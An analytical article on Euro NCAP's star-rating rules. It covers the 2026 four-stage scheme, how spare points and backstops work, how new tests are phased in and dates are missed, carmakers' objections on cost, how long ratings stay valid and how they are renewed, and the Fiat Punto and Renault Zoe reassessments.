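When the weakest stage determines the star rating, a car can lose a whole star over a tiny difference, especially as Euro NCAP rounds each stage score down, so 79.879 becomes 79. To make the rating more stable, the new scheme lets a car use up to five spare points from one stage to make up a shortfall in the stage next to it. Euro NCAP justifies this partly by saying that neighbouring stages overlap, since different technologies can address the same crash.

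Surplus points from crash avoidance can count towards safe driving or crash protection, or five can be split between the two. Surplus points from either of those can also count towards crash avoidance. No points transfer between safe driving and crash protection, or to or from post-crash safety, and a surplus can be used only once. The five-star minimum of 80 per cent from 2028 is therefore slightly less strict than it looks, because a car with 75 per cent for safe driving and 85 per cent for crash avoidance can still qualify.

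Other rules, which Euro NCAP calls backstops, stop a car from earning a high rating despite a serious weakness. Under the strictest, a car cannot get five stars, whatever its totals, if protection for the head, chest or another critical part of the body is so poor in a crash test that it scores zero. Euro NCAP calls such a part a red body region. The rule is carried over from the old scheme, and virtual tests do not trigger it.

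Some backstops link physical protection to technology that prevents crashes. A car must score at least ten of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists on impact before it can earn any for avoiding frontal collisions with them. Under a similar rule in the old scheme, a car could score in the low-speed braking tests only if its front seats earned at least 75 per cent of their whiplash points. Without such rules, a carmaker could fit better sensors and neglect the bonnet or the seats. Cars with assisted driving must also meet minimum standards for monitoring the driver and sharing control before they can earn the driver engagement points.

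Euro NCAP has changed the backstops more readily than the thresholds. In July 2026 it added the neck in rear impacts to the list of red body regions. It also reserved the right to withhold a star rating if drivers on the road found a car's warnings and interventions unacceptable, and it stopped making points for adaptive seat belts and airbags conditional on recognising an occupant's size. A carmaker planning only from the published percentages would have missed all three changes.

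### One car through three years

An invented car shows how the steps and the spare points work together. It scores 66 per cent for safe driving, 74 for crash avoidance, 83 for crash protection and 81 for post-crash safety. Suppose Euro NCAP assessed it again each year, with the same tests and results, and found no weakness that triggered a backstop.

| Year | Without spare points | With spare points |
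|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Five stars | Five stars |
| 2027 | Four stars | Four stars |
| 2028 | Three stars | Four stars |

In 2026 the car meets all four minimums for five stars. In 2027 it falls four points short in safe driving and six short in crash avoidance. Its three spare points from crash protection can be added to crash avoidance, but that raises the score only to 77, still three short. No spare points can be added to safe driving. The car still meets every minimum for four stars.

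The four-star minimum is 70 per cent in every stage from 2028, and the car has only 66 for safe driving. That score alone would give it three stars, but crash avoidance now has exactly four points to spare, which cover the shortfall. With one point less in either stage, the car would drop to three stars.

These rules have already affected ratings in 2026. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) lists the results published on 18 November for ten cars. The Nissan Leaf scored 59, 58, 78 and 85 per cent in the four stages and got four stars, although its 58 for crash avoidance was two points below the four-star minimum. It must have made up the difference with spare points from a neighbouring stage, without which it would have got three stars. Neither neighbouring stage reached its own five-star minimum, so Euro NCAP evidently counts points as spare if they are above the minimum for the star level being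 awarded, in this case four. *Testy Euro NCAP* (iMagazine, 2026) says the Leaf missed the fifth star because front corner radars, which help the car brake for crossing traffic, and a centre airbag were not standard.

The CUPRA Raval shows the limit of compensation between stages. With standard equipment, it scored 58 per cent for safe driving, 66 for crash avoidance, 91 for crash protection and 95 for post-crash safety, according to Euro NCAP (2026). Crash protection was eleven points above the five-star minimum and could have supplied the four points that crash avoidance lacked. But safe driving was two points short, and the car got four stars because crash avoidance, the only adjacent stage, had no points to spare.

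The protocol doesn't make clear whether crash avoidance may receive up to five points from each neighbour or only five altogether. The difference would matter for the Geely E2, which scored 79, 72, 86 and 95 per cent in 2026. With the same scores in 2027, it would need eight extra points for crash avoidance to keep five stars. The two neighbours could together supply those points, but only if the limit applies to each separately.

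### Keeping ratings stable while raising the standard

In 2023 Euro NCAP wrote that achieving its roadmap depended on industry engagement, and therefore on stable, feasible requirements. Some carmakers may stop trying if no affordable car can reach the thresholds. The soft landing and the spare points both address this concern.

Another stabilising measure deals with chance differences between crash tests. Since 2026 a carmaker may submit the results it expects from a full-scale crash test. Euro NCAP still crashes the car, but bases the rating on a predicted value if the measured value is within a quarter of the width of the colour band that grades that reading. Ellway and colleagues say this avoids arguments over normal variation between tests and dummies. The rule also gives carmakers a reason to predict slightly better results than they expect, since a small error in their favour would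 stand.

But the old scheme had become too easy for most cars. FIA Region I, a regional body of the motoring federation, reports in *InReview 2025 Euro NCAP celebrates landmark year with record setting safety performance* that 98 per cent of the 108 assessments in 2025 ended in four stars or more. In one batch of 23 cars, nine scored at least 90 per cent for adult protection.

Five stars are still common under the 2026 scheme. Twelve of the 14 cars in the September and November batches earned them with standard equipment. The later thresholds look much harder. With the same scores and tests, only the Mercedes-Benz GLE and BMW X5 would clearly keep five stars in 2027, with the Geely E2 in doubt, and none of the 14 would in 2028. The GLE came closest, with 74 per cent for safe driving and 87, 90 and 92 per cent in the other areas, but five spare points would raise its safe driving score only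 to 79, which is still too low. Two batches are a small sample, and carmakers have time to improve, but the announced increases leave cars further to go to earn five stars than the 2026 thresholds alone would.

Carmakers can also get a higher rating without making all the equipment standard. Euro NCAP publishes a second rating for some cars with an optional safety pack. The Raval, for example, gets four stars as standard and five with the pack. Under the 2018 rules, a pack had to be available on every version in every European market, and at least 25 per cent of the cars sold in the first three years had to have it, rising to 55 per cent in the next three. In 2023 Euro NCAP decided not to extend this policy for the time being, because the longer update cycle gave carmakers more time to adapt, but the 2026 protocol still allows optional ratings. Aled Williams, Euro NCAP's programme director,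 called the Raval's pack "a compromise". It keeps the basic car affordable, but many buyers will get the four-star version.

The soft landing also makes stars from different years harder to compare. The Lepas L6 earned five stars in 2026 with 62 per cent for safe driving and 78 per cent for crash avoidance. A car with the GLE's scores would get four stars in 2028, although the GLE did better than the Lepas in the first three stages and scored only three points lower in the last.

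## Phasing in new tests and keeping to the announced dates

The stepped star thresholds for 2026 to 2028 ease carmakers into a whole new scheme. Euro NCAP has also phased in individual tests, sometimes to give carmakers time to redesign their cars and sometimes because it was still learning how well the test worked.

### A smaller penalty at first

In the frontal crash test that Euro NCAP introduced in 2020, the car hits a barrier moving towards it. The barrier stands in for another car, and Euro NCAP deducts points if the damage to it suggests that the test car would have badly hurt the people in the other car. Thatcham Research explained that laboratories would look at the damage to the barrier as well as to the car mainly to influence the makers of larger vehicles.

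Carmakers need time to redesign a car's front structure, and Euro NCAP at first halved the largest possible deduction, from eight of the test's 16 points to four. The overall rating converts those 16 points into eight, so a car could lose at most two points there instead of four. A car that would otherwise score 88 per cent for adult occupants would get about 83 per cent after the largest halved deduction, which is enough for five stars, but about 77 per cent and four stars after the full one.

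In 2018 Euro NCAP planned to halve the deduction for two years. In June 2020 it extended the rating period to the end of 2022 and apparently extended the lower deduction too, although the amended review still describes a two-year phase-in.

A smaller penalty lets Euro NCAP run the complete test from the first day and see how every new model performs, but a car could seriously harm the people it hits and still earn five stars.

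### Accepting simpler technology for a time

Euro NCAP eased the technical requirement for child presence detection by accepting indirect sensing until 2025. An indirect system infers that a child may be in the car from signs such as someone opening a rear door before the journey, while a direct system detects the child, for example by sensing breathing or small movements.

The protocol included the end date from the start, so a carmaker that chose indirect sensing in 2023 knew the choice would earn nothing two years later. It therefore had a reason to keep working on the better system instead of settling permanently for the simpler one.

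Euro NCAP phased in driver monitoring over a longer period and raised its weight as the technology improved. In 2020 it began giving credit for early systems that infer the driver's attention indirectly, for example from steering movements. These could earn one of the 16 points for safety assist, or about 6 per cent. In 2023 it added requirements for systems that monitor the driver directly. Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* (2025) says that drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two of the 18 safety assist points in 2023, or 11 per cent, and that more advanced monitoring would be worth 25 points from 2026. The new safe driving stage has 100 points, so monitoring's share is now 25 per cent, about four times what it was in 2020.

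### A trial period for simulated crashes

Euro NCAP has twice used a trial period for far-side protection, which is protection in impacts on the side away from the driver. In one trial, under its *Far Side Test and Assessment Protocol* (2017), carmakers supplied the test data, and Euro NCAP monitored the results from January 2018 to December 2019 before counting them for cars launched from 2020.

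The physical test covers only two crashes, one with a pole and one with a barrier. Euro NCAP also wanted to know whether the protection would hold up at other impact angles and seat positions, so it added simulations. Euro NCAP's *Virtual Far Side Simulation & Assessment Protocol* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The carmaker simulates the two physical crashes and six variations of them, using a computer model of the dummy that meets Euro NCAP's requirements.
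2. It sends Euro NCAP the results at least two weeks before the physical tests.
3. It then runs the physical tests on a sled that reproduces the forces of each crash.
4. Euro NCAP compares the simulations of those two crashes with the measurements. If they match closely enough, it accepts the simulated variations as well.

Because the predictions come first, the carmaker cannot adjust them to fit the measurements. If the predictions fail the comparison, the carmaker may rerun the two simulations, but only to correct for differences in the test conditions, such as where the dummy sat. Euro NCAP can check the model this way without access to it. But the carmaker runs both the simulations and the sled tests, so the check still depends on the carmaker's own data.

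In 2024 and 2025, the injury values from the simulated variations did not affect the score. Carmakers still had a strong reason to supply valid simulations, because Euro NCAP otherwise halved their points from the sled tests, reducing the maximum from four to two.

The comparison was also loose during the trial. If a measured injury value was above half its limit, the simulated value could differ from it by up to 30 per cent of the limit. The limit for chest compression is 50 mm, so if the dummy recorded 30 mm, almost any simulated value between 15 and 45 mm passed. A separate check compared how the readings from several other sensors changed during the crash. Euro NCAP planned to narrow the 30 per cent margin by 2026 and to use the trial to set requirements for more sensors.

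The simulated variations now count toward a car's score. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2026) gives far-side protection ten of the 35 points for side impacts, and four of those ten are for robustness, meaning how well the protection holds up when conditions change.

### Credit for optional equipment

Euro NCAP's dual rating, a second rating for cars with an optional safety pack, also works as a phase-in. Under the 2018 rules, a carmaker could request a dual rating only if the basic car had at least three stars. Euro NCAP listed the eligible technologies and the years in which each could count. The June 2020 list included direct driver monitoring, emergency lane keeping and automatic braking for motorcyclists.

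The sales conditions, 25 per cent of cars in the first three years and 55 per cent in the next three, were meant to make the equipment more common over time. A carmaker that sold 100,000 cars a year and only just met both conditions would sell 75,000 cars with the equipment in the first three years and 165,000 in the next three. That is 240,000 out of 600,000, so 60 per cent of buyers would have a car without the equipment that earned the higher rating.

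The conditions are also hard to enforce, because Euro NCAP can check the first only after three years of sales and the second after six. By then the model may be close to replacement, and many people will have bought it because of the higher rating.

### Announced and actual dates

The table compares the dates Euro NCAP originally expected to start using rating changes with the dates it did.

| Change | Announced date of use | First use in the rating | Delay |
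|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 2013 | 2014 | 1 year |
| Revised whiplash test | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| Compatibility between cars | 2020 | 2020, with the penalty halved | None |
| Driver monitoring | 2020 | 2020, with direct monitoring from 2023 | None |
| Braking for head-on collisions | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year |
| Child presence detection | 2022 | 2023 | 1 year |
| New rating structure | 2025 | 2026 | 1 year |
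| Vehicle-to-vehicle communication | 2024 | Not before 2026 | At least 2 years |

No change in the table came early. The median delay is one year, whether or not vehicle-to-vehicle communication is included, and the mean for the other seven changes is about ten months. The sample is small, and the changes are not all independent, since Euro NCAP postponed head-on braking and child presence detection in the same decision. Counting those two as one still gives a median of one year.

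Some of the announced dates were firmer than others. In its 2009 roadmap, Euro NCAP said only that emergency braking was "feasible in 2013" if it had the resources. The roadmap also listed compatibility tests, which measure how well a car protects the people in the car it hits, among its last milestones, around 2015. That date was for a finished protocol, so the five years to 2020 should not be counted as a delay. Euro NCAP later set 2020 as the date for using the test, and met it.

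The date for the new rating structure became less definite until Euro NCAP settled on one in 2022. In 2017 Euro NCAP expected to phase in an approach based on types of crash from 2022 and complete it by 2025. The 2018 review listed the larger changes as "starting 2025", and the 2020 amendment listed them as "around 2025". In 2022 Euro NCAP chose 2026, and it kept to that date. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* (2026), the first two cars rated under the new structure were the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, and both received five stars.

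Vehicle-to-vehicle communication is the clearest case of Euro NCAP missing an announced date. By 2022 its speed assistance requirements covered warnings received over a data connection about roadworks or accidents ahead, but direct messages between cars were still a longer-term aim.

Euro NCAP would look less punctual if the table showed when each requirement applied in full. The full compatibility penalty and direct driver monitoring were due in 2023, three years after the dates in the table, and child presence detection required direct sensing from 2025, three years after its announced start. Some of this delay was intentional, since Euro NCAP had said in 2017 that it would introduce driver monitoring in phases. But a carmaker or buyer who looked only at the roadmap would have expected the stricter requirements much sooner.

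Carmakers also need to know when Euro NCAP will publish a protocol, because they cannot design to the details before then. The gap between publication and use has varied:

| Protocol | Published | First use | Results count towards the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical far-side test | November 2017 | January 2018, monitoring only | 2020 |
| Simulated far-side tests | May 2023 | 2024, credit for valid data | 2026 |
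| Side impact in the four-stage scheme | March 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |

With a monitoring period, Euro NCAP could start a test within months of publishing the protocol and still give carmakers more than two years before the results counted. The first full version of the 2026 side-impact protocol, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2025), came out only about nine months before use. But carmakers had already seen much of it, because the December 2024 draft, Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact* (2024), divided the points in the same way.

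### The June 2020 amendment

Euro NCAP made its largest single change to the schedule in June 2020, when it amended the rating review it had published two years earlier. It gave the pandemic's effect on the industry and on protocol development as the main reason, and also cited its better knowledge of which technologies and test tools would be ready.

| Provision | Version 1.0, June 2018 | Version 1.2, June 2020 |
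|---|---|---|
| First rating period | 2020–2021 | 2020–2022 |
| Second rating period | 2022–2023 | 2023–2024 |
| Pedestrian impact points needed before braking points count | 22 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Points for avoiding head-on collisions, second period | 3 | 1 |
| Motorcycle braking tests, second period | Turning and crossing | Rear-end and turning |
| Cyclist braking tests, second period | 3 | 5 |
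| Connected safety technology | After 2023 | After 2024 |

Euro NCAP extended the first period by a year, which postponed everything planned for 2022. Carmakers launching a model that year faced the 2020 requirements, and those preparing for the next set had two and a half years from the announcement instead of one and a half.

The lower pedestrian requirement could make a much bigger difference to an individual car. A car rated in 2020 might have scored 20 points in the impact tests and 13 of the 18 points for braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Under the old requirement it would lose all 13 braking points and score 37 per cent for vulnerable road users, which earns two stars in that area. Under the new one it would keep them and score 61 per cent, enough for five stars.

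Euro NCAP gave no specific reason for this reduction, which it made partway through a year when the old requirement already applied. It may have decided that the old rule was too harsh on cars that narrowly missed it, especially since braking for pedestrians and cyclists had been worth only 12 points before 2020. But Euro NCAP could have foreseen that problem when it set the requirement in 2018.

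The amendment also made parts of the plan more demanding. Euro NCAP tentatively added two tests for 2023, one in which a cyclist is in the path of a turning car and one in which a car door opens in front of a cyclist.

### What changed in negotiation

*Vision 2030* acknowledges that Euro NCAP also postponed or softened some of the 2023 requirements while negotiating the protocols, so the amendment is not a complete record of how they became easier. Testing organisations rarely admit this in their own plans, but the admission is of limited use because it does not list the items, give the original requirements or say who asked for the changes. Accepting indirect sensing for child presence detection and giving head-on braking a lower weight both fit the description, but either could have been Euro NCAP's own decision. If a carmaker objected to a limit in an unpublished draft and Euro NCAP relaxed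 it before publication, comparing the published versions would not reveal the change.

Some negotiation with carmakers is useful because they know whether a supplier can deliver enough sensors and whether a proposed test produces false alarms in ordinary cars. But they also benefit from an easier test, so Euro NCAP needs to check their claims against evidence from suppliers, laboratories or competing carmakers.

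### Carmakers' objections on cost and pace

Some of the most open criticism comes from companies that sell cheaper cars. Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars*, from April 2025, quotes Dacia's head, Denis Le Vot, and Citroën's head, Thierry Koskas. Both accepted the legal requirements but thought Euro NCAP asked for more than their customers wanted. Le Vot said Dacia cared about protecting people in a crash but had not joined the "active safety race for stars". The Dacia Duster, the cheapest SUV on the British market at about £18,000, had three stars.

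Koskas also objected to the pace. He said the previous Citroën C3, which once had four stars, would now get none, although the car was no less safe than before. An older car's rating is supposed to fall as standards rise, but a buyer could easily think the lower score means something is wrong with the car. Koskas also said he turned off a driver-assistance system every time he drove his own Citroën because it was annoying. If many drivers do the same, carmakers are paying for equipment that prevents few crashes.

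In May 2025 the heads of two larger groups, Luca de Meo of Renault and John Elkann of Stellantis, warned that growing regulation and trends in car design were pushing small, affordable cars off the market, according to AM-online's *Renault and Stellantis rally to save the small car from extinction*. Auto Express' *Want new small car?* reports de Meo as saying that the price of the Renault Clio had risen by 40 per cent in 15 years, largely because of EU rules on safety and emissions. These complaints are about the law, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to earn stars. But the cost of meeting the law and the cost of earning stars are connected, because EU law has made several technologies compulsory after Euro NCAP promoted them.

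The criticism has continued under the 2026 scheme. Auto Świat's *Pięć gwiazdek to już fikcja?*, published in October 2026, reports that Fiat's new head questions the value of the whole rating system and argues that drivers no longer understand it. Fiat is developing a cheap electric car that may have fewer driver-assistance systems, so it would benefit commercially if buyers paid less attention to stars.

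Richard Billyeald, a Euro NCAP board member and chief technical officer at Thatcham, answered Le Vot and Koskas in the same Autocar article. He said the law has to be a low bar, whereas Euro NCAP shows what technology can achieve. He agreed that its standards were harder to meet at a low price, but suggested cheaper cars could do well in other ways, such as by having easy-to-use systems. He also accepted that some systems irritate drivers and said Euro NCAP wanted to make people less inclined to turn them off.

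Results published in December 2026 support part of this reply. Euro NCAP compared small, cheap cars, and icar's *מבחן בטיחות לקטנות* (2026) reports that BYD did very well while Leapmotor and Chery did badly. Jervis says in *Are small cars safe?* that most small cars are safe, though not quite as safe as larger ones, and that some fall short. So a cheap car can still protect people well in a crash. But Le Vot complained mainly about electronic systems, and these crash tests do not settle that complaint. Nor do the ratings of the first two cars to get five stars under the 2026 rules, since neither is a small, cheap car.

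Euro NCAP has paid limited attention to affordability in its planning. The 2009 roadmap did not explicitly consider it, and the 2022 roadmap discussed the rising cost of living and the pressure on carmakers without estimating how much its new requirements would add to the price of a car. The carmakers quoted here do not say what an extra star would cost them either. An independent estimate of that cost for a typical small car would help show whether Euro NCAP's pace is too fast for cheaper cars or whether some companies would rather spend the money elsewhere.

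### Telling a justified delay from a captured schedule

A schedule is captured when the companies under test effectively decide when its requirements apply and how strict they are. Some delay is normal in any long-term plan, so the fact that Euro NCAP missed a date is weak evidence of capture. The reason for the delay and who gained from it are better evidence.

The delay to the whiplash test review looks justified. Euro NCAP attributed it to slow progress in a United Nations working group on head restraints. Carmakers had little reason to want the delay, because the review was also meant to simplify the test, and postponing it kept them on the longer version for two more years.

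Vehicle-to-vehicle communication is harder to judge. A car's warnings are of little use until many other vehicles can receive them, and Euro NCAP pointed out that this did not depend on the industry alone. But carmakers helped develop and promote one of the competing wireless standards, so they had some influence over the uncertainty that caused the delay.

Unready technology is a poor excuse for delaying the child presence detection requirements, because Euro NCAP wrote in 2017 that technical solutions were already available. The pandemic may well justify the move from 2022 to 2023, but accepting indirect sensing for two more years needs a separate justification, such as evidence that suppliers could not yet produce enough direct sensors. If several ordinary models already had direct sensors, the extra time mainly helped companies that had fallen behind.

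A delay should also be in proportion to its cause. A one-year extension is a reasonable response to a pandemic that disrupted both carmakers and the development of protocols. The pandemic is a much weaker explanation for the lower pedestrian requirement, which was due to last until at least the end of 2024 and applied to impact tests that Euro NCAP had run in some form since the 1990s. Euro NCAP may have had a good technical reason, but without one on record, outsiders cannot rule out pressure from carmakers.

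Euro NCAP generally explained its date changes better than its reductions in strictness. It is also more likely to relax a test than delay it, because anyone with the roadmap can see a missed date, whereas a test that starts on time with a lower limit or fewer points still appears to follow the plan. To judge the softening of the 2023 protocols, an outsider would need the original proposals, the objections to them and the number of cars on sale that could already have passed, none of which *Vision 2030* contains.

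## Dating and retiring old ratings

When Euro NCAP makes its tests harder, the cars it has already rated keep their stars. In 2026 a buyer can choose between two new five-star cars, one assessed in 2025 under the old scheme and the other under the stricter four-stage scheme. The buyer can tell which requirements each car met from the year stamp beside its stars.

Carmakers have a reason to get a rating before the rules tighten. Euro NCAP carried out a record number of car assessments in 2025, which its *InReview 2025* attributes partly to the announcement of the 2026 protocols. A company can't collect a rating long before it has a car to sell, because a model must go on sale in the calendar year of its rating. If no registrations appear by the end of the following March, Euro NCAP suspends the rating. It then cancels the rating if the protocols have changed by the time 100 cars are on the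 road.

### How long a rating lasts

Ratings used to expire after at most six years because, according to Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* (2021), the scheme would change so much in that time that citing an older result would mislead consumers. Once a rating expired, the carmaker could no longer refer to it in advertising.

Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) links expiry to the three-year update cycle instead. A rating from 2023 or later lasts for the rest of the rating period in which Euro NCAP assessed the car, plus two more periods.

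| Car rated in | Rating valid until the end of | Length of validity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2031 | About 9 years |
| December 2025 | 2031 | About 6 years |
| January 2026 | 2034 | About 9 years |
| December 2028 | 2034 | About 6 years |

A carmaker that waited from December 2025 to January 2026 faced harder tests but gained three years of validity, which weakens the incentive to rush. But a car could still be on sale with its 2026 stars in late 2034, after two further revisions.

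Euro NCAP gives the public a shorter validity period. *How to read the stars* puts it at up to six years from the award. Another consumer page also gives six years and explains that cars built after the expiry date are "unrated", while those built earlier keep their rating. The six-year figure contradicts the protocol for most cars rated since 2023.

Euro NCAP reviews each rating every 12 months while it is valid. The carmaker must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes have kept the test scores within 10 per cent of the original and the star rating at least as high. If it doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend or end the rating. Euro NCAP compares the car only with the requirements of its original test year, so a car can pass every review while falling far behind newer models.

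### Renewing the year stamp

A car that already meets the next year's requirements can get a newer date stamp without another test. *Rating Review 2023* (2023) announced that from 2026 Euro NCAP would update the stamp automatically if the car kept the same number of stars and the tests had not changed. If the tests have changed, the carmaker can ask Euro NCAP to recalculate the rating.

The rule matters most while the star thresholds are rising, because buyers can then learn more from the stamp than from the test date. The Mercedes-Benz GLE and BMW X5 already meet the 2027 thresholds but not those for 2028, so they should move to a 2027 stamp and stop there. Most other recent five-star cars should stay at 2026.

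The 2023 review also said that renewal would effectively add a year of validity. That made sense under the old six-year limit, but validity now depends on the rating period in which Euro NCAP assessed the car, so a GLE with a 2027 stamp would still lose its rating at the end of 2034. Neither the current protocol on applying ratings nor Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) mentions automatic renewal, so carmakers' only guidance is the 2023 review.

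### Carrying a rating over to another car

Euro NCAP tests one version of a model and lets other versions share the result if the carmaker can show that they perform similarly. A version whose weight is within 10 per cent of the tested car's needs no extra data to account for the difference. If the difference is between 10 and 20 per cent, the carmaker can submit its own crash data, and above 20 per cent Euro NCAP requires official tests. It also requires official frontal, side and pole tests for a battery-electric version of a car that it tested with a combustion engine.

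A carmaker can add new versions of a car to its rating for up to one rating period after the original result, and Euro NCAP judges them by the original requirements. A new version can therefore go on sale with an old rating. In December 2021, for example, the electric Mercedes EQB received the five stars that the GLB had earned in 2019, according to Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna's Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021).

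Euro NCAP has separate rules for related cars sold under different names. A partner model, which shares most of its structure with the tested car, gets its own assessment but can reuse crash results for up to two calendar years after the original stamp. A corporate twin, which is the same car under another brand, can adopt the whole rating until the end of the next rating period. A twin of a car rated in 2026 could therefore appear in 2031 with a 2026 stamp.

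If the protocols had changed since the original test, the 2021 rules also required the carmaker to show that the partner or twin would lose no more than one star under the new protocols. Euro NCAP relaxed this to two stars for 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The 2025 protocol omits the condition, which makes the carry-over rules looser on this point, although *Vision 2030* had promised stricter ones.

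A facelift (a mid-life update of a model) triggers a separate review. The carmaker should contact Euro NCAP about four months before the updated car's release, with a list of the changes and any relevant test data. If the carmaker doesn't, Euro NCAP may assume the car no longer deserves its rating.

### Testing a car again

Euro NCAP distinguishes a retest from a reassessment. A retest repeats part of an assessment, and its result replaces the original, which Euro NCAP never publishes. A carmaker can ask for one if a test reveals an unexpected problem and the test took place no later than four months after the first customer deliveries. The carmaker must find the cause, fix it in production, update the cars already built and pay for the work.

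In a reassessment, Euro NCAP applies its current requirements to a model that already has a rating and publishes the new result alongside the old one. Within the same rating period, a carmaker can request a reassessment only if it expects a safety improvement to raise the score in at least one stage by 10 per cent or more. If the gain turns out smaller, the original rating stands and Euro NCAP does not publish the new result on its website, so the carmaker risks little beyond the cost.

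Nobody else, including Euro NCAP's members, can nominate a car until its rating expires or fails a review, so longer validity also means a longer wait for an independent reassessment. In the two best-known cases, the Fiat Punto and the Renault Zoe, the car had stayed on sale for many years after its first test.

### The Fiat Punto, 2005 and 2017

In 2005 the Fiat Punto, then called the Grande Punto, earned five stars for adult protection and three each for child and pedestrian protection, according to Carbuyer's *Zero-star safety rating for Fiat Punto*. Fiat made no major revisions to the car afterwards, and in December 2017 the Punto became the first car to receive no stars.

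The Punto received zero stars because it scored 0 per cent in safety assist. Wheels24's *Crash tests Fiat's Punto scores zero stars for safety* (2017) explains that the car's only standard equipment in that area was a seat-belt reminder for the driver. It did well enough in the other three areas for at least two stars.

The Punto's fall from five stars to none makes the change in the tests look larger than it was. Euro NCAP had no overall rating in 2005. If it had already based one on the weakest area, the Punto would have received three stars. Two of the five lost stars therefore came from combining the areas, and at most one came from tougher requirements for protecting adults, children and pedestrians. The rest came from safety assist, which had no rating of its own in 2005. The car could have lost all five stars without becoming less safe. This breakdown is rough because a star did not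 represent the same performance in both years.

A Fiat spokeswoman responded that safety was "of the utmost importance", according to Auto Express' *Fiat Punto scores first ever zero star Euro NCAP safety rating*. Matthew Avery of Thatcham told the magazine that the result showed Euro NCAP had moved on and Fiat had not. That describes the scores fairly, but whether Fiat should have spent money updating a 12-year-old car is a separate question. Other companies did update theirs. In the same round of tests, the facelifted Toyota Yaris kept its five stars, while the Alfa Romeo Giulietta, Ford C-MAX, Opel Karl and DS 3 dropped to three, according to Euro NCAP's *Fading Stars* (2017).

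### The Renault Zoe, 2013 and 2021

The Zoe's case is more complicated because Renault changed the car. The scores come from Euro NCAP's *Renault ZOE* (2013) and from the test sheet reproduced in ADAC's *Euro NCAP Test 2021* (2021). The last column applies the 2021 star thresholds to each area separately.

| Assessment area | 2013 | 2021 | Stars allowed by the 2021 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult occupants | 89% | 43% | One |
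| Child occupants | 80% | 52% | Two |
| Pedestrians (2013), vulnerable road users (2021) | 66% | 41% | Three |
| Safety assist | 85% | 14% | None |

As with the Punto, the Zoe's safety assist score was low enough on its own to give the car zero stars. In 2013 the Zoe earned 7.7 of nine points for safety assist, including three for stability control and three for seat-belt reminders. By 2021 stability control earned no points, the reminders earned one, and most of the 16 points were for automatic braking and lane support. Renault sold both as options, so Euro NCAP did not count them. Almost all of the drop in score came from the harder scale, although the standard speed system may also have become simpler. In 2013 it showed the speed limit from a digital map, but the 2021 sheet lists only a limiter that the driver sets.

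The scale also explains most of the drop for vulnerable road users. The Zoe scored the same for head impacts (14.2 points) and leg impacts (6 points) in both years, but lost two points for the pelvis. On the old total of 36 points, it would have scored 61 per cent in 2021, five percentage points less than before. Euro NCAP had since added 18 points for automatic braking to the total, which caused the other 20 percentage points of the drop.

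Renault made the Zoe itself worse at protecting adults. The original side airbag protected the head and chest, but the version of the car introduced in 2020 had a less effective one that protected only the chest. In the 2021 pole test, the driver's head hit the pole. The Zoe had earned 5.8 of eight points in the 2013 pole test, but it earned none in 2021, when all six of its side-impact points came from the barrier test.

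If the Zoe had earned the same share of the pole-test points as in 2013, it would have gained about 4.4 points and scored 55 per cent for adults instead of 43, enough for two stars in this area instead of one. This estimate attributes the whole loss to the airbag, so it is too high if the pole test had also become harder. The airbag did not affect the overall rating, because the Zoe's safety assist score alone would have given it zero stars.

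Renault replied that the Zoe was safe and met all regulatory standards, which were becoming stricter all the time (Carey, 2021, *Renault Zoe goes from hero to zero in European safety agency rating*). Stricter standards account for most of the lost points in two areas. But Renault did not address the airbag, and no change in the scale can explain why a newer car protected its driver's head less well.

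Buyers could not have learned this from the year stamp. If Euro NCAP applied its six-year limit, the 2013 rating expired in January 2020, and the facelifted car then had no current rating until December 2021. In the year to October 2021, the Zoe was Europe's third best-selling electric car. Under today's rules, a car should lose its rating at the facelift review if the carmaker makes a similar airbag change during the validity period and reports it.

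### Software updates after the test

Carmakers can now update a car's software wirelessly after selling it, which can change how the car behaves. In *Vision 2030* (2022), Euro NCAP acknowledged that these over-the-air updates challenge "the concept of a valid rating" and promised a policy for updates that affect a car's overall performance.

Software updates are harder to handle than changes in production. Under the 2021 rules, when a rating ended, Euro NCAP published the identification number of the last car it covered. This works when a part such as an airbag changes, because cars built before the change keep the old part. But a software update can alter cars that are already on the road, and two cars built on the same day may behave differently if only one owner installs it.

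An update changed the BYD Atto 3's grade in Euro NCAP's separate grading of assisted driving. In 2024 the system scored 55 per cent for assistance and 35 per cent for safety backup, which measures how well the car copes in critical situations, and Euro NCAP graded it "Not Recommended". After the update, the same cars scored 60 and 72 per cent and moved up to "Moderate", EVmagz reports. A redesigned system for the 2025 model year earned "Good". Euro NCAP told owners of older cars to make sure they installed the update, since cars without it still had the system graded "Not Recommended".

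The rules for 2026 deal with software in three ways:

- Test cars must have the latest software for the model. The laboratory checks the version shown on the car's screen, and Euro NCAP publishes it with the rating.
- The annual review covers software as well as hardware, with the same 10 per cent limit on changes in test scores.
- Safety equipment that requires a paid subscription does not count as standard. A subscription must be free while the rating is valid and for at least six years for any car registered in that time.

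An owner can now compare the software version in the car with the one that Euro NCAP tested. But a carmaker may send several updates between annual reviews, and Euro NCAP relies on the company to confirm that the updates have not made the car worse. A small decline can also go unrecorded. If an update cut a test score from 90 to 82 per cent but the car kept all its stars, the published result could stay the same.

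### Whether buyers and advertisers look at the date

Euro NCAP tells carmakers to include the year in every advertised star rating, and its *Visual Identity Guidelines 2026* (2026) make the date stamp part of the official logo. A carmaker with a second rating for an optional safety pack must also show the basic rating wherever the pack is not standard.

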